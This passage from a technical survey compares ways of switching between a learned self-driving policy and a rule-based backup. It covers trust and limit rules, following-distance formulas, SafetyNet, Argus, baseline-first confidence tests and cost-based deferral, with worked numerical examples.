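In more than 6,000 simulated runs, they also measured how much less the neural network drives when the model of the car is uncertain. With exact parameters and exact knowledge of the car's position, the network drove about 80% of the time. When the program had to allow for errors of 20% in the parameters, the share fell to 63%, and at 45% it fell to 38%. When the car had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the corresponding shares were 77%, 58% and 1.6%. The network was the same throughout. It drove less because the monitor could rule out a collision less often, and in the 1.6% case the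 backup drove almost all the time.

### A minimum following distance

A car cannot drive in traffic and stay safe against everything other people might do. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, no action protects it if all the cars around it steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye therefore set a more modest aim with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car should never cause an accident, and it should leave enough room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They start from five rules: a car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and it should take care where visibility is poor and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

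They turn the first rule into a minimum distance. Imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes some time to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. It then brakes, but only gently. The two cars must not touch before both have stopped, which requires a gap of at least:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{hard}}} \right]_+$$

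v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_gentle is the minimum braking the rear car must apply afterwards, and b_hard is the maximum braking expected of the front car. The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s when the front car brakes hard, at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes gently, at 4 m/s². During the reaction time, it travels 10 metres at its original speed plus 0.375 metres from the acceleration. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs another 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which a car at 20 m/s covers in a little over two seconds.

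If the gap falls below this value, the rear car must start braking within its reaction time, at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the gap is sufficient again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. The gap is safe at the start, and whenever it becomes too small, the required braking either restores it or stops the car before a collision. The monitor can also check each road user separately and apply the strictest resulting limit, so it needs little calculation even in heavy traffic.

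All of this holds only if the front car does not brake harder than 8 m/s². The monitor cannot determine how hard another car can brake, so a very cautious designer might assume that the front car could stop instantly. The last term then disappears and the required gap becomes 68 metres. In city traffic, other cars would constantly pull into such a gap. A designer who keeps the 8 m/s² limit for the front car and assumes that the rear car will brake equally hard needs only 14 metres. Three sets of assumptions about the same two cars thus give limits of 14, 43 and 68 metres, each with a proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values, which could differ between wet and dry roads and between human and robotic drivers.

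The formula would not help at the junction because the car that runs the red light comes from the side. The rules on right of way and avoidable accidents apply instead. A green light gives the self-driving car right of way, but the system should still brake if it can do so without causing another crash.

### Rule checks on city streets and in simulation

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, used a limit rule on a real car in San Francisco. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and ran fixed checks on each of its paths. A path failed if it required more steering or acceleration than the car could manage, ran a red light or stop sign, violated another vehicle's right of way, left the road, or came too close to the predicted position of another road user. When a path failed, a simpler program generated several paths along the lane to hold speed, keep a distance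 or stop. Of those that passed the same checks, it chose the one most similar to the learned path.

In simulated replays of 80 hours of recorded driving, this reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Close calls fell from 74.5 to 45. Uncomfortable braking events fell from 313 to 24, so the checks did not simply replace crashes with hard stops. However, events in which the car fell well behind the human driver's speed and position rose by 29.5%.

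Some of the failures the checks caught show why confidence is a poor guide. The planner tended to treat all vehicles as if they were about the same size, which brought it too close to buses, and it also cut corners. Buses and corners are common in San Francisco, so a measure of unfamiliarity might well have stayed low, but a simple geometric check found the errors. Vitelli and colleagues also found few collisions with the checks in place even when they had trained the planner on less than 50 hours of data and it drove badly on its own.

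The planner then drove more than 150 miles on public roads with safety drivers on board, merging and passing parked cars. The checks handed control to the simpler program for about 7.9% of the driving time. This was a useful demonstration, but the distance was too short to confirm the collision rate, because a rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles predicts fewer than one collision in 150 miles. The checks also relied on the car's own perception system, so they could not respond to a road user that the system missed. In one simulated failure, the car had drifted close to the centre line, which no check prohibited, when an oncoming vehicle abruptly changed speed. By then, even the replacement path passed uncomfortably close to that vehicle.

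In the same year, *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presented Simplex-Drive, which follows the original Simplex design more closely. A policy that learned by trial and error drives the car. The backup excludes any speed and direction that would lead to a collision with another moving vehicle, and both the backup and the switching rule have a formal proof of safety. Chen and colleagues report that, in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the system always stayed safe without driving any worse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, point out that these tests left out real sensor perception. The positions of other vehicles are among the hardest things to determine in a real car, so the perfect safety record applies to an easier problem than real driving.

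Wang and colleagues tested their own system, Argus, with perception from simulated cameras. It predicts how the car and its surroundings will move over the next three seconds and checks whether their outlines overlap. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the car's outline to 130% of its true size and those of other vehicles to 200%. It also checks for ignored stop signals and for a car stalled in a dangerous place. A single alarm does not trigger a takeover because predictions can change from one check to the next. In the standard setting, the monitor acts on a predicted collision only after four alarms in five checks. The backup then plans a way around stationary obstacles and uses a car-following formula to set the speed.

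Three learned policies each drove 220 short simulated routes full of hazards, with and without Argus. On average, Argus raised the share of routes completed without a violation from about 15% to 37%. Across these and a set of longer routes, it prevented 64% of violations. But the policies drove very badly without Argus and still drove badly with it. One of them, UniAD, had 10.7 collisions per kilometre on the short routes without Argus and 4.9 with it. No policy completed any of the 20 long routes without a violation, with or without Argus.

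Wang and colleagues' formal guarantee assumes accurate perception, so they repeated the tests with exact information from the simulator to see whether perception errors caused the remaining crashes. Stop-signal violations disappeared, but UniAD still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre. Most of the remaining collisions must therefore have another cause, such as wrong predictions of what other road users would do or a backup that could not get out of the way.

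Argus was also more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a failure. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. With camera perception, the monitor caught 94% of the cases that needed a takeover, but only 64% of its takeovers were necessary. Argus might also be too slow outside the simulator. Each check took about 365 milliseconds, mostly to build an overhead view from the camera images. Wang and colleagues note that UniAD takes longer than this to produce a path. But at that pace, four checks on a real car would take almost 1.5 seconds, in which it would travel 29 metres at 20 m/s.

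### The red-light experiment

Janssen and colleagues tested the limit rule on a case almost identical to the one at the junction. Their learned policy, TransFuser++, plans a target speed and ten positions one metre apart along the path. They based their system on the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The network plays the fast role, and an optimising planner, in the slow role, takes over when the network's path is too risky.

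To measure the risk, the monitor draws a map of the surroundings on which each hazard forms a hill. Another road user adds:

$$r = A\,e^{-d^2/2}$$

A is the height of the hill and d is the distance from its centre, in units of its width. Larger vehicles have wider hills, which also stretch further along the direction of travel than to the sides. Written rules set the height. An ordinary car usually gets a height of 3, or 4 if it is in front and the self-driving car could reach it within two seconds. Pedestrians can get up to 7. Lane markings, the road edge, lanes for oncoming traffic and junctions where the self-driving car does not have right of way also add risk.

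The monitor predicts where the car and other road users will be at each moment, adds up the risk at the car's position and takes the highest total along the path. If this exceeds 0.7, the backup takes over. For example, if the risk around another car is modelled as a hill of height 4, a path that passes two widths from the hill's centre has a risk of 4e⁻² = 0.54 and is allowed. At one and a half widths the risk is 1.30, and the monitor switches to the backup. The planned path is only about 12.5 metres long, so at 10 m/s the monitor checks only the next 1.25 seconds.

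An approaching ambulance can trigger the deferral rule even before it is on a collision course with the self-driving car. Under the written rules, the self-driving car loses its right of way when an emergency vehicle is close to the junction, so entering the junction is already risky. An ordinary car that runs the light doesn't have this priority, so whether it triggers the deferral rule depends on its predicted position.

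Janssen and colleagues built 160 simulated scenarios in which another vehicle runs a red light. They combined four junctions, four starting distances, five speeds from 35 to 55 km/h, and either a car or an ambulance. They designed each scenario so that a collision was likely unless the self-driving car reacted. They also ran a newer learned policy, TransFuser v6, without any backup. The table gives the number of scenarios with each kind of failure.

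| Failure | TransFuser++ alone | TransFuser++ with monitor and backup | TransFuser v6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Collision with the road layout | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Car outside its lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The drop from 48 vehicle collisions to 5 is the 89% reduction that Janssen and colleagues report in their summary. That figure leaves out seven collisions with trees and fences, a kind that never happened when the network drove alone. If we include them and assume that no scenario had both kinds of collision, the total fell from 48 to 12, a reduction of 75%, which is still a large improvement. Hitting a fence may also be less harmful than being hit from the side at 55 km/h, but the experiment did not measure the severity of collisions.

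All seven new collisions happened in one of the four junction set-ups. The optimising planner was right to steer away from the other vehicle, but its path needed a sharper turn than the car could make at that moment, so the car drifted out of its lane and hit something at the kerb. The monitor had correctly detected the danger, so a better threshold would not have helped. A check like the one in SafetyNet, which also tests the replacement path for physical feasibility, might have prevented these collisions.

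The newer policy had 8 collisions without any backup. It was slightly worse than the combined system at avoiding other vehicles but had fewer collisions overall. This weakens the case for the monitor as a permanent solution, because ordinary progress in training achieved about as much as adding a second controller. It doesn't refute the limit rule, because the newer policy still crashed in one scenario out of twenty and nobody has tested whether the same monitor would have caught those eight cases.

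Several features of the experiment make it hard to apply the result to a real car. Janssen and colleagues set the threshold of 0.7 by trial and leave a more principled choice to future work. The monitor received exact speeds and map data from the simulator. The calculations ran slower than real time, and the simulation waited for them to finish. Since every scenario contained a vehicle running a red light, the results do not show how often the monitor would interrupt a normal drive. With a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of these cases, the monitor might also intervene whenever a bus passes in the next lane.

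### Limits that stop harmless driving

A cautious limit will interrupt a lot of driving that would have ended well. In one setting tested by Musau and colleagues, the gap-following program drove five runs between obstacles and other cars without a collision, although the monitor, which observed without intervening, classified 36% of the program's commands as unsafe. The program tended to pass close to walls and did so skilfully. In another setting, the path-following program had fewer than 4% of its commands classified as unsafe but collided in every run. The share of commands classified as unsafe is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a controller is.

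A more cautious monitor can make the whole system worse, even if it catches more failures. Wang and colleagues tested Argus with UniAD on ten routes, using different safety margins. With their standard margins, the car completed 60% of the routes without a violation, the monitor missed none of the necessary takeovers, and two thirds of its takeovers were necessary. When they enlarged other vehicles to three times their size, the monitor still missed none, but only 43% of its takeovers were necessary and the success rate fell to 20%. Without any margins, the success rate was 40%, because the monitor missed a third of the necessary takeovers. Ten routes are too few to find the best margin, but the results suggest that missed takeovers and unnecessary ones both lower the success rate.

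Supporters of the limit rule can reply that these are faults of particular limits, and that engineers can fit a limit more closely to the real danger. Musau and colleagues' program removes false alarms without weakening its guarantee by recalculating its rectangles in smaller steps. Better measurements of the car's brakes and position have the same effect. Other ways of tightening a limit reduce its protection. In the two-car example, assuming that the rear car will brake harder shortens the required gap from 43 to 14 metres, but the shorter gap is safe only while the road is dry enough for such braking. Argus reduces false alarms by waiting for several warnings, which uses up time that the backup may need. On the ten routes, acting on the first warning instead lowered the share of takeovers that were necessary from 67% to 30%.

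Engineers can also layer the limits so that a small breach has small consequences. SafetyNet already does this to a degree by choosing the permitted path closest to the learned one, so a path that cuts a corner may need only a slight correction. A system could go further by setting an outer limit at which the car slows down while the policy keeps steering, and an inner limit at which the backup takes full control. The policy could then briefly cross the outer limit, for example to pass a badly parked van, as long as the car stays out of immediate danger and can still return to a state that is safe in the long run. Layering makes early interventions milder, but the inner limit must still leave the backup enough time and space to act.

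## Keeping the conventional controller in charge until the learned one proves better

The trust rule and the limit rule both leave the learned policy in control until an alarm goes off. Developers who already have a working rule-based controller can reverse this default, letting that controller drive and having the learned policy take over only when there is good evidence that it drives better. Researchers usually call the rule-based controller in this arrangement the baseline.

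Under this approach, developers should never end up with a worse car than the one they already had. Replacing the conventional controller outright would improve driving in some situations and worsen it in others, and nobody can be sure beforehand which. If the learned policy gets control only in the kinds of situation where it has proved better, it can be useful long before it is good everywhere. A policy that has learned only roundabouts can drive at roundabouts, and its poor motorway merging does no harm because the conventional controller still does the merging. Because the monitor compares the two controllers, this approach also avoids a problem with the trust rule, which hands control to the backup when the learned policy looks unreliable, even if the backup would do worse.

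### Difficulty and confidence

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, let the learned policy act only when the rule-based controller seems to be in difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, adding points for good driving and deducting them for bad. They wanted reliable improvements even from a policy that was "not-well trained". They estimated confidence from the recorded training data using the Lindeberg-Lévy theorem, the basic form of the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve that narrows as results accumulate. On a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combined system did better than either controller alone.

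On the country road with the hay bale, a rule-based planner might find no permitted way past and stop. That meets the difficulty condition, but a learned policy that has never encountered a bale does not meet the confidence condition, so the car stays stopped. The difficulty condition also works only if the system can detect the baseline's problems. At the junction, a baseline that wrongly predicts that the crossing car will stop will drive on without any sign of trouble, so the learned policy will not get control even if it would have braked.

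### A lower bound on the learned policy's return

The total number of points that a controller collects over a drive is its return. A simple rule would give control to whichever controller has the higher average return, but an average over a few drives may be high by luck. The stricter test calculates a value that the learned policy's true average probably exceeds, called a lower confidence bound, and requires this value to be higher than the baseline's return B:

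$$\bar G - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} > B$$

Here Ḡ is the learned policy's average return over n trials, and s is the standard deviation of those returns. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound.

Suppose the baseline's return is 80, and the learned policy averages 85 with a standard deviation of 15. After 9 trials, the lower bound is 85 − 1.645 × 15/3, or about 76.8. This is below 80, so the baseline keeps control, although the learned policy has the higher average. After 400 trials with the same average and standard deviation, the bound is 85 − 1.645 × 15/20, or about 83.8, and the learned policy takes over because there is now enough evidence that it is better.

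In this example, the learned policy would take control at 25 trials. If it were ahead by one point instead of five, it would need 609 trials, so small improvements take far more data to confirm than large ones. The factor 1.645 is also slightly too small for nine trials, because the standard deviation is a rough estimate. Correcting for this lowers the bound from 76.8 to about 75.7.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies a lower-bound test to each new version of a policy, because further training can make a policy worse. The new version has not driven yet, so the test estimates its return from recordings of the current version. It weights each recorded drive by the probability that the new version would have made the same series of choices, divided by the probability for the current version. It then draws 2,000 random samples from the weighted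 results and uses their averages to calculate a lower bound with 90% confidence. The new version replaces the current one only if this bound exceeds the current version's estimated return.

In this design, the rule-based controller sets a separate floor on performance, because the learned policy drives only where it does better than the rules. Hu and colleagues point out that a floor alone does not ensure that each update improves the policy. The policy could get steadily worse and still remain above the floor.

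They tested the method in two simulated emergencies, one where a truck cut in 15 metres ahead and one where a car 10 metres ahead braked hard. Its final returns were 44.7% and 108.2% higher than those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method whose performance also fluctuated more during training.

However, the weights can make the estimate unstable. If the new version is 10% more likely than the old one to make the recorded choice at each of 50 steps, that drive gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Each round of data collection adds only 26 drives to the test set, so a single drive could dominate the result. The test works best when the new version is very similar to the old one, but that is also when switching to the new version offers the least improvement.

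### Comparing the controllers at every step

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares individual actions instead of whole policies. The baseline generates seven possible paths, rejects those that would lead to a collision if other vehicles moved as a simple model predicts, and takes the best of the rest. If none is safe, it brakes. The learned policy chooses from the same kinds of path.

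Ten networks, each trained on a different random part of the data, estimate the return from each action. The car takes the learned policy's action only if that action passes three checks. Its average estimated return must be at least as high as that of the baseline's action, a large enough share of the networks must estimate a higher return for it, and the training data must include enough examples of both actions in similar situations. Otherwise, the car takes the baseline's action.

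The estimates assume that the baseline drives after the action in question. If one learned action followed by baseline driving is at least as good as baseline driving throughout, the system loses nothing by taking that action. The same is true at every later step, so a car that makes only such substitutions never has a lower expected return than the baseline, as long as the estimates are correct.

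Zhou and colleagues tested this on a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights in CARLA. The car made 1,000 attempts at each stage of training, and an attempt failed if the car collided or stood still for five seconds. The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training. On its own, the learned policy did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps, so deploying it alone before then would have made the car worse, whereas the combined system was already useful.

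In one recorded turn, the learned policy started into the junction and then chose to continue in a situation for which it had no training data. The variance of the networks' estimates had risen from 0.007 to 0.028 in a fifth of a second. The baseline took over and braked almost to a standstill, and the learned policy completed the turn after it regained control.

The training count matters because networks can agree even where they have no data. Their variance was 0.005 in a situation they had trained on 431 times and 0.017 in one they had never trained on, a fairly small difference. Adding the count improved the success rate, but requiring more than about 80 earlier training updates could lower it again, because the system then rejected good actions. For the fully trained policy, performance also fell when Zhou and colleagues required more than 40% of the networks to support an action. Requiring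 strong evidence before using the learned policy therefore gives up some of its benefit.

### A test vehicle and a human-guided baseline

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report the main road test of this approach in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In the dynamic version, the car keeps learning from data it collects while driving, without a long period of training beforehand. The method uses a worst-case confidence value to decide whether the learned policy is an improvement. The researchers tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They report that the system matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage of learning.

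This is better evidence than simulation alone, because the method had to work with real perception, localisation and control software. But it cannot establish a very low rate of fatal accidents, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, replace the rule-based baseline with a learned one. A person supervises a policy in simulation and takes the wheel when necessary, which produces a basic human-guided policy in about an hour. A copy of this policy then continues to learn by trial and error. The copy drives only when it has an estimated probability of more than 85% of earning a higher return than the human-guided policy:

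$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_r - Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2}}\right) > 0.85$$

Q_r and Q_g are the expected returns of the copy and the human-guided policy, and σ_r and σ_g are the standard deviations of their predicted returns. Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve.

With expected returns of 85 and 80 and a standard deviation σ of 15 for each, P is about 0.59, so the human-guided policy drives. Under the lower-bound test, the copy would have taken over after 25 trials. The tests differ because σ measures how much individual drives vary, and much of that variation may remain however much data the program collects. With the same σ, the copy would need an expected return of about 102 to take over under the test based on P.

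The probability test made learning more stable but did not prevent a decline. During the second stage of training, performance fell by 70% when the copy simply replaced the human-guided policy, by 50% when the program switched between them by comparing average returns, and by 20% when it used the probability test. By the end, the share of simulated drives that reached their destination had risen from 83% to 91%. There were about 36 collisions in the supervised stage and 140 in the much longer second stage. Li and colleagues then trained a small vehicle on campus roads, with a person ready to intervene. It completed its training route, and on a second route it got past a parked vehicle and through a busy junction.

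Li and colleagues also present a theorem that limits how far the combined system's return can fall below that of the human-guided policy. The theorem assumes that the returns have limited variance. More seriously, in the proof they derive an upper limit on the copy's advantage in situations where the human-guided policy drives, then use it as a lower limit in situations where the copy drives. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

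*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) presents a method in which the learned policy drives by default. The paper criticises safe-improvement methods, including the 2023 work by Cao, Jiang and colleagues, because they often need a lot of data and may become unreliable when conditions change sharply. Its own method has a similar weakness, since the danger signal may be wrong in highly unusual situations or when sensors fail. The paper describes the method as a way to reduce risk, not as "a guarantee of absolute safety".

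### Whether the system is never worse than the baseline

The claim that performance never falls below the baseline can hold only for the return the designers chose. Zhou and colleagues gave their policy one point for a successful turn and none for a collision or getting stuck. Suppose a baseline gets stuck in 300 of 1,000 attempts and collides in 28, while a learned policy gets stuck in 20 and collides in 80. The success rate rises from 67.2% to 90%, so the learned policy counts as a large improvement even though it collides almost three times as often. A designer can correct this with a large penalty for collisions, but must then decide how many successful turns are worth one collision.

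Whether Li and colleagues' final system drove better than a person also depends on the measure. The system earned an average return of 393, while the human drives they recorded for comparison averaged 378. It also had fewer collisions per drive, but it reached its destination in 91% of drives, compared with 97% for the human drivers.

The trials must also come from comparable situations. Zhou and colleagues count training examples by dividing the range of each measurement into about ten bands. If it takes twelve numbers to describe the position, speed and heading of three vehicles, there are about 10¹² combinations of bands. Their roughly 300,000 training frames can cover only a tiny fraction of these. Wider bands would put more examples in each group, but the program might then treat a car 20 metres away and one 40 metres away as the same situation. Even a large number of results from dry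 roads may be misleading in the rain.

Even with comparable trials, the estimate can be badly wrong if serious failures are rare. For example, a learned policy might score 86 on almost every drive but have a crash that scores −10,000 once in 1,000 drives. Its true average is about 76, which is worse than the baseline's 80. But 400 trials have a 67% chance of including no crash. In that case, the trials average 86 with very little variation, and the policy easily passes the lower-bound test. The bell curve is a poor approximation here because one rare event has such a large effect on the average.

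A 95% bound also allows some errors. If a learned policy is slightly worse than the baseline in 1,000 different kinds of situation, it may pass the test by luck in up to about 50 of them. Testing again after every few drives gives it more chances to pass by luck. Designers can require a higher confidence level to reduce these errors, but the baseline will then keep control longer in situations where the learned policy is better.

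### Rare situations and scarce data

The most serious objection to this approach is that the baseline tends to be weakest in rare situations, where there is also the least data. If one kind of blocked junction comes up once in 10,000 miles, collecting 25 trials takes 250,000 miles, even if the learned policy drives every time. Since the baseline is in charge by default, the learned policy may not drive there at all. The system could therefore improve steadily in ordinary traffic while repeating the same mistakes in rare situations.

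Zhou and colleagues argue that the baseline should drive where data are scarce. This prevents an untested policy from making things worse, but it doesn't help when the baseline itself is about to fail. They acknowledge that real roads may require far more data than the single junction they studied did, so a learned policy could remain unreliable for a long time. They reject training the policy to avoid unfamiliar situations, because a car cannot choose what it encounters on the road.

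*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) proposes a way to act when data are scarce. The planner generates several policies with different degrees of caution and evaluates each with a set of models trained on different samples of the data. It scores each policy by the lowest of the models' estimates and chooses the policy with the highest score. If three models give a bold policy 95, 90 and 50 points and a cautious one 75, 74 and 70, the planner chooses the cautious policy, although the bold one has the higher average. This method protects against a danger only if at least one model predicts it.

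Developers can also create rare situations in simulation. The August 2026 paper altered recorded traffic so that other vehicles cut in more dangerously, and trained its policy on these altered scenes. In altered scenes not used for training, the policy collided in 13.2% of drives, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement learning policy. A lower-bound test could use thousands of such drives, but it would show only that the learned policy is better in the simulation, and real drivers may behave differently from simulated ones.

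The objection is weaker where the baseline performs very badly, because a large advantage takes few trials to prove. In the same paper, a conventional planner guided a small robot vehicle past fixed obstacles in all 40 attempts. When another vehicle moved across the robot's path, the planner succeeded in only 18 of 40 attempts, while the learned policy succeeded in all 40. After five successes in a row, the 95% lower bound on a policy's success rate is about 55%, which is high enough for it to replace a baseline that succeeds half the time. On a public road, however, running those five trials would mean letting an unproven policy drive in the situations where the baseline performs worst.

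## Choosing the controller with the lower expected cost

A fourth view is that the system should estimate, at each moment, the expected cost of letting each controller drive in the present situation, and use the one with the lower cost. Neither controller should be the default, and no single alarm should determine the choice. Distrust of the policy and a breached limit both count as evidence about the cost, but either can be outweighed if the backup would do worse.

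### The threshold depends on the backup

Suppose that the learned policy would cause harm in the present situation with probability p, and the backup with probability q. Harm costs H. Switching costs d even if nothing goes wrong, because it delays and jolts the passengers. Leaving the learned policy in charge has an expected cost of pH, and switching has an expected cost of qH + d. The system should therefore switch when pH is greater than qH + d. Dividing by H gives:

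$$p > q + \frac{d}{H}$$

Only the ratio d/H matters, so the designer does not need to assign a monetary value to a crash. If one harm is as bad as 1,000 needless switches, d/H is 0.001.

With that ratio, suppose the learned policy has a 1% chance of causing harm. On an empty street, the backup can brake with a 0.1% chance of harm. The threshold is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, or 0.2%, so the backup should take over. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, hard braking might have a 2% chance of causing harm. The threshold is 0.021, or 2.1%, so the learned policy should keep control. The policy's risk is the same in both places, so a rule based only on that risk will give the wrong result in one of them.

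Under this rule, the car also doesn't need to stop for the hay bale. If both ways around it are fine and the policy will commit to one of them, p might be 0.0005. That is less than d/H, so switching isn't worthwhile even with a perfect backup. In the red-light case, p might be 0.5 and q 0.1, so the backup should take over however confident the policy is. The rule works here only if the monitor bases p on the other car's movement rather than the policy's confidence.

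If the two controllers tend to cause different kinds of harm, as in the red-light experiment by Janssen and colleagues, the designer needs to assign a separate cost to each kind. A designer who counts all collisions as equal may reject a backup that makes crashes less severe.

### From rejecting to deferring

The rule has a long history in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a program should reject an input, or decline to label it. In the usual version, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the most likely label is correct with probability m, using it has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the program should reject the input when 1 − m is greater than c. With c = 0.2, it labels an input only when it is at least 80% sure of the label. In driving, p corresponds to 1 − m, and q + d/H corresponds to c.

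*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, c, depends on the input, so the required confidence does too. The rule still doesn't specify where that cost comes from. When a rejected medical scan goes to a doctor, for example, the cost includes the chance that the doctor also gets it wrong.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) addressed this with "learning to defer", which replaces the constant penalty for rejection with the loss caused by whoever decides next. For example, a program that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer would pass these cases to a doctor under the reject option. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this form, the program should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that rejecting is the special case of deferring in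 which the next decision-maker has the same expected loss on every input.

Later work gives nearly the same rule as the one for driving. In *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), deferring costs β, plus α if the expert is wrong. If the expert is wrong with probability q, the expected cost is αq + β, which is qH + d with α = H and β = d. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a model that is already trained and fixed, which is to defer if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of using the expert.

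A car's choice of controller affects what happens next, unlike a classifier's decision about a single input. If the backup brakes now, it may still be in control three seconds later with another car close behind. The probabilities p and q must therefore cover both the period until control could change again and what happens after that. Zhou and colleagues handled this by assuming that the baseline drives after the action in question.

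### When a constant threshold is enough

Many systems ignore q and switch when p, or some measure of uncertainty, exceeds a constant. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines when this works in a cascade, where a small model labels each input and passes it to a larger model if its confidence is too low. The best rule uses the larger model when the gain in the probability of a correct answer exceeds the cost of running it. A constant confidence threshold gives the same result if the larger model is equally reliable on all inputs. In driving, a constant threshold is therefore sure to be right only if q and d/H are constant.

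A constant threshold on p also works when q varies, as long as ranking situations by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. For instance, if the backup always halves the risk, q is p/2 and the rule becomes p > 2d/H. But the two rankings differ when the backup handles some situations well and others badly. An emergency brake, for example, may be excellent for a stopped car ahead but useless for a car approaching from behind.

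Jitkrittum and colleagues call such a model a specialist, and show that a confidence threshold can send the specialist inputs that the first model handles better. A threshold also passes on inputs that neither model can label better than chance, which wastes effort. The junction hidden by a hedge is a similar case.

A system can compare the two controllers in training without doing so on the road. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, the expert controller takes over at the danger threshold whether or not it would do better. When the policy later learns from the takeover, the program compares the estimated values of the two actions and gives the expert's action more weight only if its value is higher. A system could in principle use the same estimates to choose which controller drives, but they would then have to be correct before the action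 is taken, not just useful on average.

### The four rules in one example

This example uses invented numbers to show how q affects the choice of rule. In 10,000 encounters with other traffic, the learned policy would cause harm in 10, which are the hard cases. One alarm measures distrust and the other detects a breached limit. Each catches 90% of the hard cases and goes off falsely in 1% of the 9,990 ordinary ones. The backup causes harm in 20% of the hard cases it takes over. The calculation assumes that the two alarms are independent, although in a real car they often fail together because they rely on the same sensors.

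With one alarm, as under the trust rule or the limit rule, the monitor catches 9 hard cases and misses 1. The backup causes harm in 20% of the 9, or 1.8. The roughly 100 false alarms add 0.2 if the backup causes harm in 0.2% of ordinary cases. Counting the missed case as one harm, the total is 1 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 3.0 expected harms.

Under the either rule, the learned policy keeps control in a hard case only if both alarms miss it, which happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of hard cases, or 0.1 cases. The backup takes over in the other 9.9 and causes harm in 1.98. At least one alarm goes off in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of ordinary cases, or about 199, which adds 0.4 harms. The total is 2.5 harms.

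Under the both rule, the monitor catches 90% × 90% = 81% of the hard cases. It misses 1.9 of them, and the backup causes harm in 20% of the other 8.1, or 1.62. Both alarms go off falsely in only 0.01% of ordinary cases, or about one case, which adds almost nothing to the total of 3.5.

If the backup instead causes harm in 2% of ordinary cases, needless switches cause ten times as much harm. The table's last two columns give the expected harms at each rate.

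| Rule | Missed hard cases | Harms by backup in hard cases | Needless switches | Total harms at 0.2% | Total harms at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Trust rule or limit rule | 1 | 1.8 | 100 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Either rule | 0.1 | 1.98 | 199 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Both rule | 1.9 | 1.62 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The ranking of the rules reverses when the backup changes, even though the learned policy and both alarms stay the same. The "either" rule is the best of the three with the safer backup, and the "both" rule is the worst. With the more dangerous backup, the "either" rule causes almost twice as many harms as the "both" rule.

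The reason lies in the roughly 200 encounters in which exactly one alarm goes off, because the either rule uses the backup in all of them and the both rule in none. Only 1.8 of these encounters are hard cases, so p is about 0.9%. At the lower figure, the backup would cause about 0.76 harms, so q is about 0.4% and the system should switch. At the higher figure, it would cause about 4.3 harms, so q is about 2.2% and the learned policy should keep control. When both alarms go off, p is about 89% and the backup should take over at either figure.

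All the rules lead to the same number of harms, about 3.5, when the backup causes harm in about 0.73% of ordinary cases. Because the two alarms are equally good, the number of harms from a rule that uses only one of them is always exactly halfway between the numbers from the either rule and the both rule, so a one-alarm rule is never the best choice here.

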